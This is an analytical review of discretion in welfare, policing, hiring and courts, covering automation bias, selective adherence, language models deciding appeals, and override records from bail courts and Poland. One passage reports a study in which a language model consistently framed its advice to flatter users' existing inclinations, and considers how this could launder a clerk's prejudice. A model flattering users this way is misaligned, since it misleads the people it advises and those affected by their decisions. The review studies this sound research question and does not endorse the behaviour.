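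The researchers nevertheless present the calendar pattern only as a description of when caseworkers used discretion, because ordinary working schedules could also produce it. Fewer staff work at weekends, so difficult decisions may wait until Monday. A different mix of cases could also raise the share that caseworkers override, since households that have waited all weekend may be in worse shape and the routine may suit them less well. A larger number of cases would not by itself raise that share. The researchers also tested whether free places in transitional housing mattered more as the fiscal year went on, and found no evidence of this.

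There are two more reasons for caution. The calendar pattern comes mainly from downgrades, which in the paper's terms save the budget, rather than from upgrades, which spend it. For upgrades alone, neither Mondays nor any month differed significantly from the comparison period. The model also gives little reason to expect an early peak. In the paper's two-period examples, the caseworker overrode more often in the first period only when all households would benefit almost equally, and even then the difference was slight.

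### What the model takes for granted

The caseworker in the model sees the true gain from every override. Real officials have to guess, and the model leaves out the harm from bad guesses. A caseworker who overrides at random adds nothing to total welfare on average, because the second household is as likely to benefit less as to benefit more, and every such override takes a place from the needier household. American officers who supervise people after a conviction may override a risk score to account for facts it misses, but *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement in prediction. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a caseworker with imperfect information could apply the threshold to the expected gain, but they are unsure whether the override rate would then still be independent of the size of the gains.

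Bias does more damage than random error. Suppose the better-off household belongs to a group the caseworker favours, and the caseworker overestimates its improvement by s. In the last period of the exponential example, this caseworker overrides 82% of the time instead of 50%, and the average gain falls from 0.5s to 0.37s. Nearly two in five overrides make matters worse. A supervisor who sees only the higher override rate cannot tell whether the caseworker is biased or has had an unusual run of cases.

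The model also counts only total welfare, so an accurate override can never be a loss. Someone who believes that the neediest should come first, even when others would benefit more, would disagree. But the default of strict ranking can produce very large relative gaps between social groups as resources shrink, as Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Suppose two groups have fifty members each, and one group holds eight of the top ten ranks. With a hundred places, everyone gets one, but with ten places, members of that group are four times as likely to get one as members of the other. An override that goes to whoever gains most might narrow or widen such a gap.

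Finally, the caseworker knows K from the start. St. Louis caseworkers had no recorded quota, so the study had to rely on free places. American food assistance does have a formal limit on exceptions. Adults without dependants whom the rules class as able to work can receive benefits for only three months in any 36, unless they meet work requirements or qualify for an exemption. Each state also receives discretionary exemptions, equal in number to 8% of the people the limit covers, and each exemption gives one person one more month. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Fiscal Year 2026 Allocations of Discretionary Exemptions for Time-Limited Participants* (2025) lists 82,580 new exemptions for Florida and 343 for New Jersey. States receive none for areas where the government has waived the time limit.

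Even this budget is uncertain while states are using it. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service did not publish the 2025 totals, which include exemptions left over from earlier years, until May, more than seven months into the fiscal year. Mistakes can also use up the budget. New Mexico and North Dakota have negative balances, one because it overused exemptions in 2009 and the other because it misreported its use. Neither can grant exemptions until it clears its negative balance.

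Not every agency uses its exemptions to help the people who would gain most. Oklahoma's human services department uses them only to cover months of benefits that it paid in error. This may spare people the consequences of the department's mistakes, but it leaves no exemptions for claimants whose circumstances the rule-makers did not foresee.

### Capping overrides or discouraging them

An institution can cap overrides or make each one take effort, and these have different effects in the model. At the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department in California, an officer who wants to depart from a risk score must email a justification to a supervisor and wait for approval. Suppose an officer without a cap treats this effort as equal to a gain of s. In the exponential example, the officer then overrides 18% of the time. If the gains become ten times larger and the effort stays the same, the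 rate rises to 45%. A fixed amount of paperwork therefore discourages overrides with small gains and allows more overrides when more is at stake, which a cap does not do. However, the officer makes the effort and someone else receives the gain, so an officer who cares little about the outcome may never ask.

Under a cap, a low override rate is poor evidence that the default works well. Caseworkers who follow the threshold rule override equally often whether the gains are trivial or enormous, provided the distribution of gains has the same shape. A manager who wants to know how much benefit is lost to the cap would have to look at the cases in which staff wanted to override and did not. The theorem is also a reason not to set one target rate for every office, since an office that sees rare emergencies should override more sparingly than one that sees many similar small problems. Another option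 is to exempt emergencies from the cap.

The threshold also depends on when exemptions expire. *Abuse in Plain Sight* (2024), from the Foundation for Government Accountability, an advocacy group that favours strict work requirements, objects that states had stockpiled millions of food assistance exemptions and could grant them for any reason, with little accountability. Since October 2025, states have been able to carry over only the exemptions they earned in the previous year. This shrinks the stockpile, but an exemption that is about to expire is worth little to a state that saves it, so a state that follows the threshold rule would grant exemptions more freely as the deadline approaches.

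A falling threshold also treats like cases differently. In the two-period example, a household that would gain 0.4s is refused in the first period, but an identical household gets the place in the second if the override is still available. The difference would be hard to explain to the first household. It is noise in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's sense, and here it results from using the budget as well as possible.

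Some limit on exceptions is unavoidable when places are scarce. But when a clerk excuses a claimant for arriving at two o'clock instead of nine, the next claimant usually loses nothing. In the model, capping such overrides can only reduce welfare. Any justification for a cap must therefore come from factors the model leaves out, such as the cost of wrongly paid benefits, or evidence that officials misjudge cases or favour some claimants over others.

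## Controlled experiments: people advised by software, and language models deciding alone

A cap on exceptions matters only if officials want to depart from what the software recommends. To find out whether they do, researchers give people the same case with different advice and compare their decisions. The researchers look mainly for two kinds of mistake. Automation bias means following a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Selective adherence means following the output only when it fits what one already believes.

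In the case of the woman who missed her nine o'clock appointment and came at two, a clerk with automation bias would stop her payment because the software proposes it, although the file records her visit. A clerk who adheres selectively would read the file, decide she is the unreliable type and accept the proposal, but override the same proposal for a more likeable claimant.

### Officials who receive a prediction

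Automation bias first became a concern in aviation and health care, where people work with highly reliable systems for years. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested whether it extends to public administration. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the expert's, but this leaves open whether they relied too much on both.

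In a second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of low performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. But a third study, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

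In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested professional intuition instead of prejudice. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had learned from interviews which location officers would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually escape by motorway in fast cars. For each scenario, the researchers randomized whether the system recommended the expected location and whether it explained its recommendation.

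Officers rated their trust in the advice on a seven-point scale. They rated advice that fitted their professional judgement about 0.38 points higher than advice that went against it, and explanations made no significant difference to trust. Each additional point of trust was associated with roughly 25% higher odds of following the advice.

Selten and his co-authors concluded that officers follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but the effect appears modest in their figures. They linked agreement to following only through officers' trust in the advice, and by that route the odds of following rose by about 10% when the advice matched officers' views. Officers still placed some trust in advice that didn't match, rating it between 4.7 and 5.0 on average, above the middle of the scale.

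Explanations did no better in a later experiment on predictive policing with retired officers and lay people. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared explanations in text, pictures and a mixture of both. The mixture increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and no version helped people trust the system to the right degree.

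### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight on people who hire and lend for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. The researchers then trained software to predict from personal details who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

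Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers paid them according to the performance of one applicant they had chosen. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the generic system and a third had advice from the fair system. The software showed how each characteristic affected its assessment, and the researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

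The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so the warning did not help. Their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before the task, Germans had tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italians. Some professionals overrode the fair system's suggestions to suit their own preferences.

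Although the overseers were equally likely to follow either system's advice, they may not have followed it often. *Fair decision-making* (2024), the EU Policy Lab's earlier account of the same study, reported that they largely ignored it. A professional who wanted to earn more had a reason to use the generic system, because it predicted performance more accurately than the fair one on the data behind both systems (about 91% against 85%). In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A person may therefore notice that advice is discriminatory and still follow it, which neither automation bias nor selective adherence quite describes.

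People followed biased advice much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment on screening job applications. According to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, in the trade publication HCAMag, participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no advice in the first round. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. With no advice or neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

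These results may differ because the participants had different things to rely on besides the advice. The police officers had their experience, and the professionals had stated their preferences before they saw any advice. The people screening applications had four equally good candidates, and nothing in the files contradicted the recommendation. Strictly speaking, they did not show automation bias, because no evidence showed that any single recommendation was wrong. The discrimination was visible only across many choices, so an official who considers one case at a time would not see it.

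### Advice from a language model

The systems in these experiments gave a recommendation and at most a short reason. A language model can hold a conversation, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that its fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such advice also changes what people do. Participants decided how to donate real money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. The chatbots shared more facts and gave more reasons than the human advisers, and participants judged them more rational, trustworthy and convincing. However, donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

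Maier's result is a reason for caution about the police experiment, which used trust ratings to explain behaviour. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, but Maier's participants trusted chatbots more than people and donated no differently. However, people may have firm views about a personal choice such as a donation, and an official with forty unfamiliar files to finish may rely on advice more.

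Advice given in conversation can also lean towards what the person already favours, which a fixed score cannot do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each consulted a language model on ten tasks, drawn from thirty that ranged from investing money to judging public policies. On all thirty tasks, the model framed its advice in favour of the participant's first inclination, and it was more often flattering than critical. The researchers warn against assuming that this always harms decisions, because a flattering reply can still contain facts and counterarguments that the person had overlooked.

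In a benefit office, this makes the two mistakes harder to tell apart. A risk score does not depend on what the clerk thinks of the claimant, so a clerk who follows it selectively must sometimes override it. But a clerk who tells a language model that a claimant seems to be making excuses may get back a well-argued case for stopping the payment. The clerk can then act only on prejudice while following the system every time, and the record would show no overrides.

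### Why one remedy does not fit both mistakes

Someone with automation bias has not properly checked the advice, so the remedy is to make checking easier and more likely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* reviews research showing that people are especially likely to skip the check when they have a lot to think about. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that having to account to others for one's decisions reduces it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how well a system performs. Such measures would help the clerk who overlooked the note about the two o'clock visit.

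Most of it would do little about selective adherence. A clerk who adheres selectively already compares the advice with a prior belief, so giving that clerk more time and encouraging overrides may increase the belief's influence on the outcome. The agency needs to address the belief instead, for example by hiding a claimant's nationality when it is irrelevant, or by comparing how often a clerk excuses claimants from different groups. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. HCAMag reports that bias in the job application experiment fell by 13% when participants took a test of unconscious associations before they began.

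The two remedies can also work against each other. Requiring written reasons for every override, as the San Luis Obispo probation department does, may deter staff from overriding on a whim, but it makes accepting a wrong recommendation easier than overriding it. It also misses every case where a prejudiced clerk agrees with a prejudiced system. To catch both kinds of mistake, a supervisor would also have to read a sample of accepted recommendations.

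The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. Guidance can cover known weaknesses, such as a bias against women, but not circumstances nobody has foreseen.

### A language model in the judge's seat

If people check software unreliably, an institution might let the software handle the unforeseen case itself. According to Posner and Saran, Engel and McAdams ran a small test of this using Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. They asked a GPT model which objects, such as bicycles and skateboards, count as vehicles, and its answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well. But knowing how people use a word does not show when to depart from that usage, as Fuller's military truck illustrates.

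In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had a language model decide a whole appeal. They repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A court had convicted a senior military officer of aiding atrocities by supplying the forces that committed them. The issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that the officer had directed the aid specifically towards the crimes.

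Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Half the judges received an earlier decision of the tribunal that supported the conviction, and the others received one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The experimenters regarded this difference as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the group differences they report.

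| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |

The judges responded to the defendant's character and hardly to the precedent. Overall, they upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it. The students and GPT-4o followed the precedent and were hardly affected by the defendant's character. Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism, in which a judge follows the legal materials. Legal realism is the view that judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy.

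Posner and Saran's description of GPT-4o as a competent judge who applies precedent correctly seems generous, because the lower half of the table shows that the model upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that precedent required it to reverse. They acknowledge a possible bias towards upholding convictions. The judges' figures are also uncertain, because only about eight judges received each version of the case and all had to finish within an hour. In three instances, a judge voted to reverse the conviction but gave written reasons that supported upholding it.

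The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too. Its opinions mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but said it was no excuse. They also had it read Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 story about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat one of their group. Five fictional judges reach conflicting decisions for different philosophical reasons. GPT-4o predicted that, in the war crimes case with a precedent for conviction and a sympathetic defendant, two of these judges would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when the researchers asked it to decide the case itself under each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When asked to decide as a realist, it gave policy reasons for the result that the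 precedent already required.

This result weighs against the hope that a model will fill gaps in the rules, because the model could describe a purposeful departure from the rule but did not make one. But the test case offered weak grounds for an exception. Regret after a war does not obviously justify clearing a man of helping to commit atrocities, so a model that ignores it may be right.

Newer models also mostly ignored sympathy. The researchers expected models that could read the full case file to respond to sympathy more, because GPT-4o had received summaries of the long documents, and the summaries might have lost subtle cues. But they also report that the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o had received in full. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3 Pro both read the full file, but only Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy, so input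 length cannot be the whole explanation.

Because GPT-4o decided like students, Posner and Saran infer that it was a worse judge than the professionals. The argument is weaker for later models. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges' by about 60. A model that always followed the precedent would show almost exactly those differences, and it would resemble the students only in the direction it leaned.

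### Following the law when the law leaves room

A second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), separated strict rules from looser standards. It used a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A woman suffers severe injuries in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the amount depends on which state's law applies. The friends live in one of the two states and have the accident in the other.

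Judges who learned they were in Wyoming had to apply a rule that called for the law of the state where the accident happened. Those in South Dakota had a standard that called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that state to be the one where both friends lived.

By that measure, the judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, as did Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and GPT-4o 90%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. Posner and Saran see a clear trend towards what they call "error-free allegiance to formalism". GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and developers have released stronger models since.

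The law, as the experimenters read it, required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in only 31%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. The judges did not favour whichever party was more sympathetic. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to take two-thirds of the award from a badly injured woman, and that the looser standard gave them latitude to avoid doing so. If so, these judges did what GPT-5 never did and departed from the law because its literal result seemed unacceptable, as Lipsky's frontline workers do.

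Whether they made a mistake depends on what the standard means. Under it, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. The official commentary says only that a shared home state is "likely" to be the right one. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. Posner and Saran are not convinced that such an answer is wrong. In the South Dakota half of the experiment, then, decisions counted as following the law may have done little more than agree with the experimenters.

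GPT-5's answers there are still defensible. Its written opinions cited the relevant South Dakota cases and explained why they applied. Posner and Saran found the opinions clear and accurate throughout. On this evidence, a good language model can reach an answer a lawyer would respect even under a vague standard.

The experiment nevertheless made the work easier than it often is in a benefit office. The model received findings of fact, a legal argument for each side and the full text of every source those arguments cited, so nobody had to discover that a fact was missing. A claimant seldom arrives with two opposing briefs, and someone has to ask why she was late before anyone can weigh her answer. A driver's file would not have mentioned that a traffic sign was missing.

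### What the experiments cannot score

Experimenters usually build a right answer into the task so that they can count errors. Posner and Saran say they used an invented dispute partly because the correct outcome in real cases is often unclear. This method suits the study of two failures that an agency might worry about, ignoring evidence and misreading a clear rule. It works badly for gaps in the rules, because an experimenter who declares one outcome correct has already filled the gap and can only measure who agrees.

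Using human judges as the benchmark does not solve this, because they disagreed with each other. Law students are no better, and neither is the literal rule when following it produces a bad result. Researchers could instead ask experienced officials to assess the reasons for each decision without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. This would test whether a decision is defensible without assuming that each case has only one right answer, although the officials might reward fluent writing over careful inquiry.

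The same difficulty arises earlier, when annotators choose between answers to train a model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* compared annotators' choices in two datasets with the answers each stated principle favoured, and found that the annotators had excessive discretion.

Companies pass annotators' choices on to a language model in two steps. They train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer annotators would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The paper found that reward models can closely copy the priorities annotators showed when principles conflicted, but the second step may not carry those priorities over to the language model. When a claimant's privacy conflicts with giving a full explanation, for example, the language model's choice may reflect neither the written principles nor the priorities of the people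 who judged the training answers. This is an odd form of designer discretion because the outcome depends on training choices, yet nobody may have intended it.

### Whether the answer stays the same

A defensible answer is less useful if the next claimant with the same facts gets a different one. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version of the car accident case, but earlier models were often inconsistent. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win invented disputes. Some models gave different answers when asked the same question again in up to half of the disputes, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

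Changing the randomness setting can also change a model's decision. In the war crimes case, GPT-4.1 tended to follow the precedent at one level of randomness and to do the opposite at a slightly lower one. An official who chose the level when installing the software might not know that it affected legal decisions. Posner and Saran cite other researchers who found that small changes in the wording of a question could change a model's answer, but when Posner and Saran tried some changes themselves, GPT-5's decisions did not change.

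A model can be consistent and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the car accident case because it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule. It apparently applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of its instructions. An agency that used the model for every case would make this mistake in every Wyoming file.

Real files also contain other people's opinions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested language models that act as judges and can inspect the evidence themselves, and found that a false claim from an earlier screening could still change the verdict. This resembles automation bias, except that here the software defers to an earlier result. An old, mistaken fraud warning in a benefit file could have the same effect. Telling the model to ignore all earlier findings is a poor solution, because the researchers found that suppressing the influence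 of such claims can also remove helpful corrections.

These experiments did not test Alkhatib and Bernstein's doubt about whether software can recognise a new kind of case. In the war crimes case, a different precedent changed many models' decisions without retraining, but the experimenters had supplied that precedent.

### Authority to make an exception

Reaching sensible answers every time would not give a model the right to depart from a rule. A clerk can excuse a late arrival because a statute or a superior gives the clerk that power, and someone can withdraw it. An agency could delegate this power to a model, within legal limits, but it would have to decide which rules the model may relax and who is accountable for the result.

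Posner and Saran doubt that voters or politicians would accept machine judges they could not influence through appointments or similar means. They also see a difficulty with building a model that behaves like the judges in their experiments. None of those judges cited sympathy as a reason, although it seems to have affected their decisions in the war crimes case. A model that copied them would make exceptions on one ground and justify them on another. People tolerate some of this from judges, perhaps without knowing it, but an agency could hardly specify it in a software contract.

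*Judge AI* suggests that software might decide low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically and the public accepts that they should, with human judges able to review the outcome. A person would keep the authority to make exceptions, but would be in much the same position as the professionals who oversaw the hiring software, with a recommendation already made and limited time to question it. The software's written reasons would be more persuasive than a score, and where the rules leave a true gap, the reviewer would have no correct answer to compare them with.

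## Records and field trials: how often people override, and whether it helps

Agencies' records show what officials do when someone's benefits or freedom depend on the decision, which is not the case in most experiments. The easiest figure to take from these records is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that officials change. It is also easy to misread, as a Polish system for sorting unemployed people shows.

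### Fewer than six changes in a thousand

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to put each unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles. The software used the answers to 24 questions, eight of which, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the person and chose the remaining answers from fixed lists. The software added up points and proposed a profile, which determined the kinds of help the person could apply for. About a third of people were given the third profile, which excluded them from the job centres' regular programmes. The few special programmes meant for them hardly existed in practice, and nobody could appeal against a profile.

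Counsellors could change the proposal. Nearly half of them (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, but together they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles, according to labour ministry figures from 2015 given in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

A counsellor who wanted to change a profile had to type a justification. The software warned that it registered every change, so counsellors knew the ministry could check. AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. By 2015, 69% of the interviews lasted four minutes at most, or about fifteen seconds a question.

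Automation bias may also have played a part, but these are mostly facts about the workplace. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, groups the influences on staff oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It criticises earlier research for focusing on the mental limitations of individual users.

Counsellors still had a good deal of influence over the result before the software calculated it. One question was about what made it hard for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if employers were turning the person down for lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin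 research institute HIIG, describes clerks who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, and many others who accepted the computer's result. A counsellor who chose answers to get a particular profile had no need to override the result, so the ministry's figure leaves out much of the discretion that staff used.

The figure also does not mean that staff were content. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

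### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 proposals from their software.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 8 | 200 | 20 |
| Overrides | 6 | 6 | 180 |
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Overrides that create a mistake | 0 | 0 | 165 |
| Mistakes left at the end | 2 | 194 | 170 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, 0.6%, which is close to Poland's. In Office A the software is good, and the staff catch three-quarters of its few mistakes. In Office B the software is poor, and the staff, who may be rushed or afraid of their supervisor, catch only 3% of its mistakes. Office C would have made only 20 mistakes if its staff had accepted everything, yet they override thirty times as often as staff in the other two offices, which a visitor might mistake for healthy independence.

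The override rate is the only one of these figures an agency can normally count. To tell the offices apart, someone has to find out which proposals were wrong.

### When researchers know the score was wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. The software marked the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. For a time, a fault made the software read some facts about families as zero when they were not. The county was open about the fault, and researchers could recalculate the scores that staff should have seen. Most were close to the scores displayed, but some were far off.

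In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova analysed 11,802 reports in which staff had a real choice. Staff took the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have rated as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They still overrode it, and did so more often when it marked a report by mistake. They investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that it marked by mistake.

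Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Reports that should have carried the mandatory mark were about equally likely to be investigated however low the displayed score was.

A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the formula should have produced. The researchers could not tell whether the formula was right about the family. A report without a mandatory mark may also deserve an investigation, so the 57% were not all mistakes. And the staff may never have noticed the errors. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct family history, so they might have reached the same decisions by relying on those sources and giving the score little weight.

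This made no difference to the families, but it matters for other agencies. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and they leave open whether staff who arrived later would do as well. An agency that stops teaching people to read the records, or takes away their access to them, may lose this protection.

The study also has evidence that the staff chose well. Among the families they investigated with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county went on to offer services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the county has no such finding for families that the staff decided not to investigate.

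### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call it the selective-labels problem when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. It is especially awkward in bail cases, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside. If a judge overrides the software to release someone who is then arrested again, the mistake appears in the raw records, but if the judge overrides it to detain someone, the records can't show whether that person would have behaved well.

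In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Software recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

Judges differ in how many people they release, and a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one without being any better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss a court date or are arrested again. The researchers would compare that 18% with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of those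 people, so the records don't show how they would have behaved if released.

Other judges can supply it. The court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge received a similar mix of defendants. Take only the defendants in that lowest-scoring 80%. Suppose one judge released 80% of them and 14% of those released got into trouble, while a more lenient judge released 90% and saw 15%. If the pattern continues in a straight line, a judge who released them all would have seen 16%. That is the estimate for the algorithm, and the first judge's 18% is two points worse. (These numbers are invented, but the steps are those of the study.)

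This assumes that the line can be extended to 100%. The extension is usually short, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and other ways of drawing the line gave similar results. It also assumes that judges aimed only to prevent misconduct while releasing most people. The law in that city allowed them no other aim, though they may have had one anyway. Without the comparison between judges, we could learn almost nothing from the records. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly.

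In a study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues estimated that judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% above the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Better and worse judges overrode the software about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that the worse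 judges released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate showed no such drop.

Letting only the best judges override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them, even though the overall split between better and worse judges is fairly clear. Age, politics and years of experience don't help identify the better judges. The only notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

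The study is strong evidence against discretion exercised with little input from the defendant. These judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. A defendant with an unusual explanation had little chance to give it. The results don't show how the same judges would have done if they had heard defendants' explanations.

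### Incentives and other aims

Factors unrelated to the case also affect how often judges override algorithmic advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so following the advice more often did little to improve safety.

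A recommendation can affect decisions even when it contains no new information. In Kentucky, bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this difference as a natural experiment and found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on official advice presumably has less to fear if it goes wrong. In an earlier version, Albright reported that some judges followed the advice more than others, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

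This complicates the case for asking staff to follow the software more closely. If all of them did, the gap between people with equal scores should shrink, but if only some do, the benefit goes to the people who happen to come before them.

A good override is harder to define in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, evaluated the use of risk scores for people convicted of felonies in Virginia. Their 2019 working paper had already shown that judges paid attention to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the published version reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggested to the researchers that the judges had other aims.

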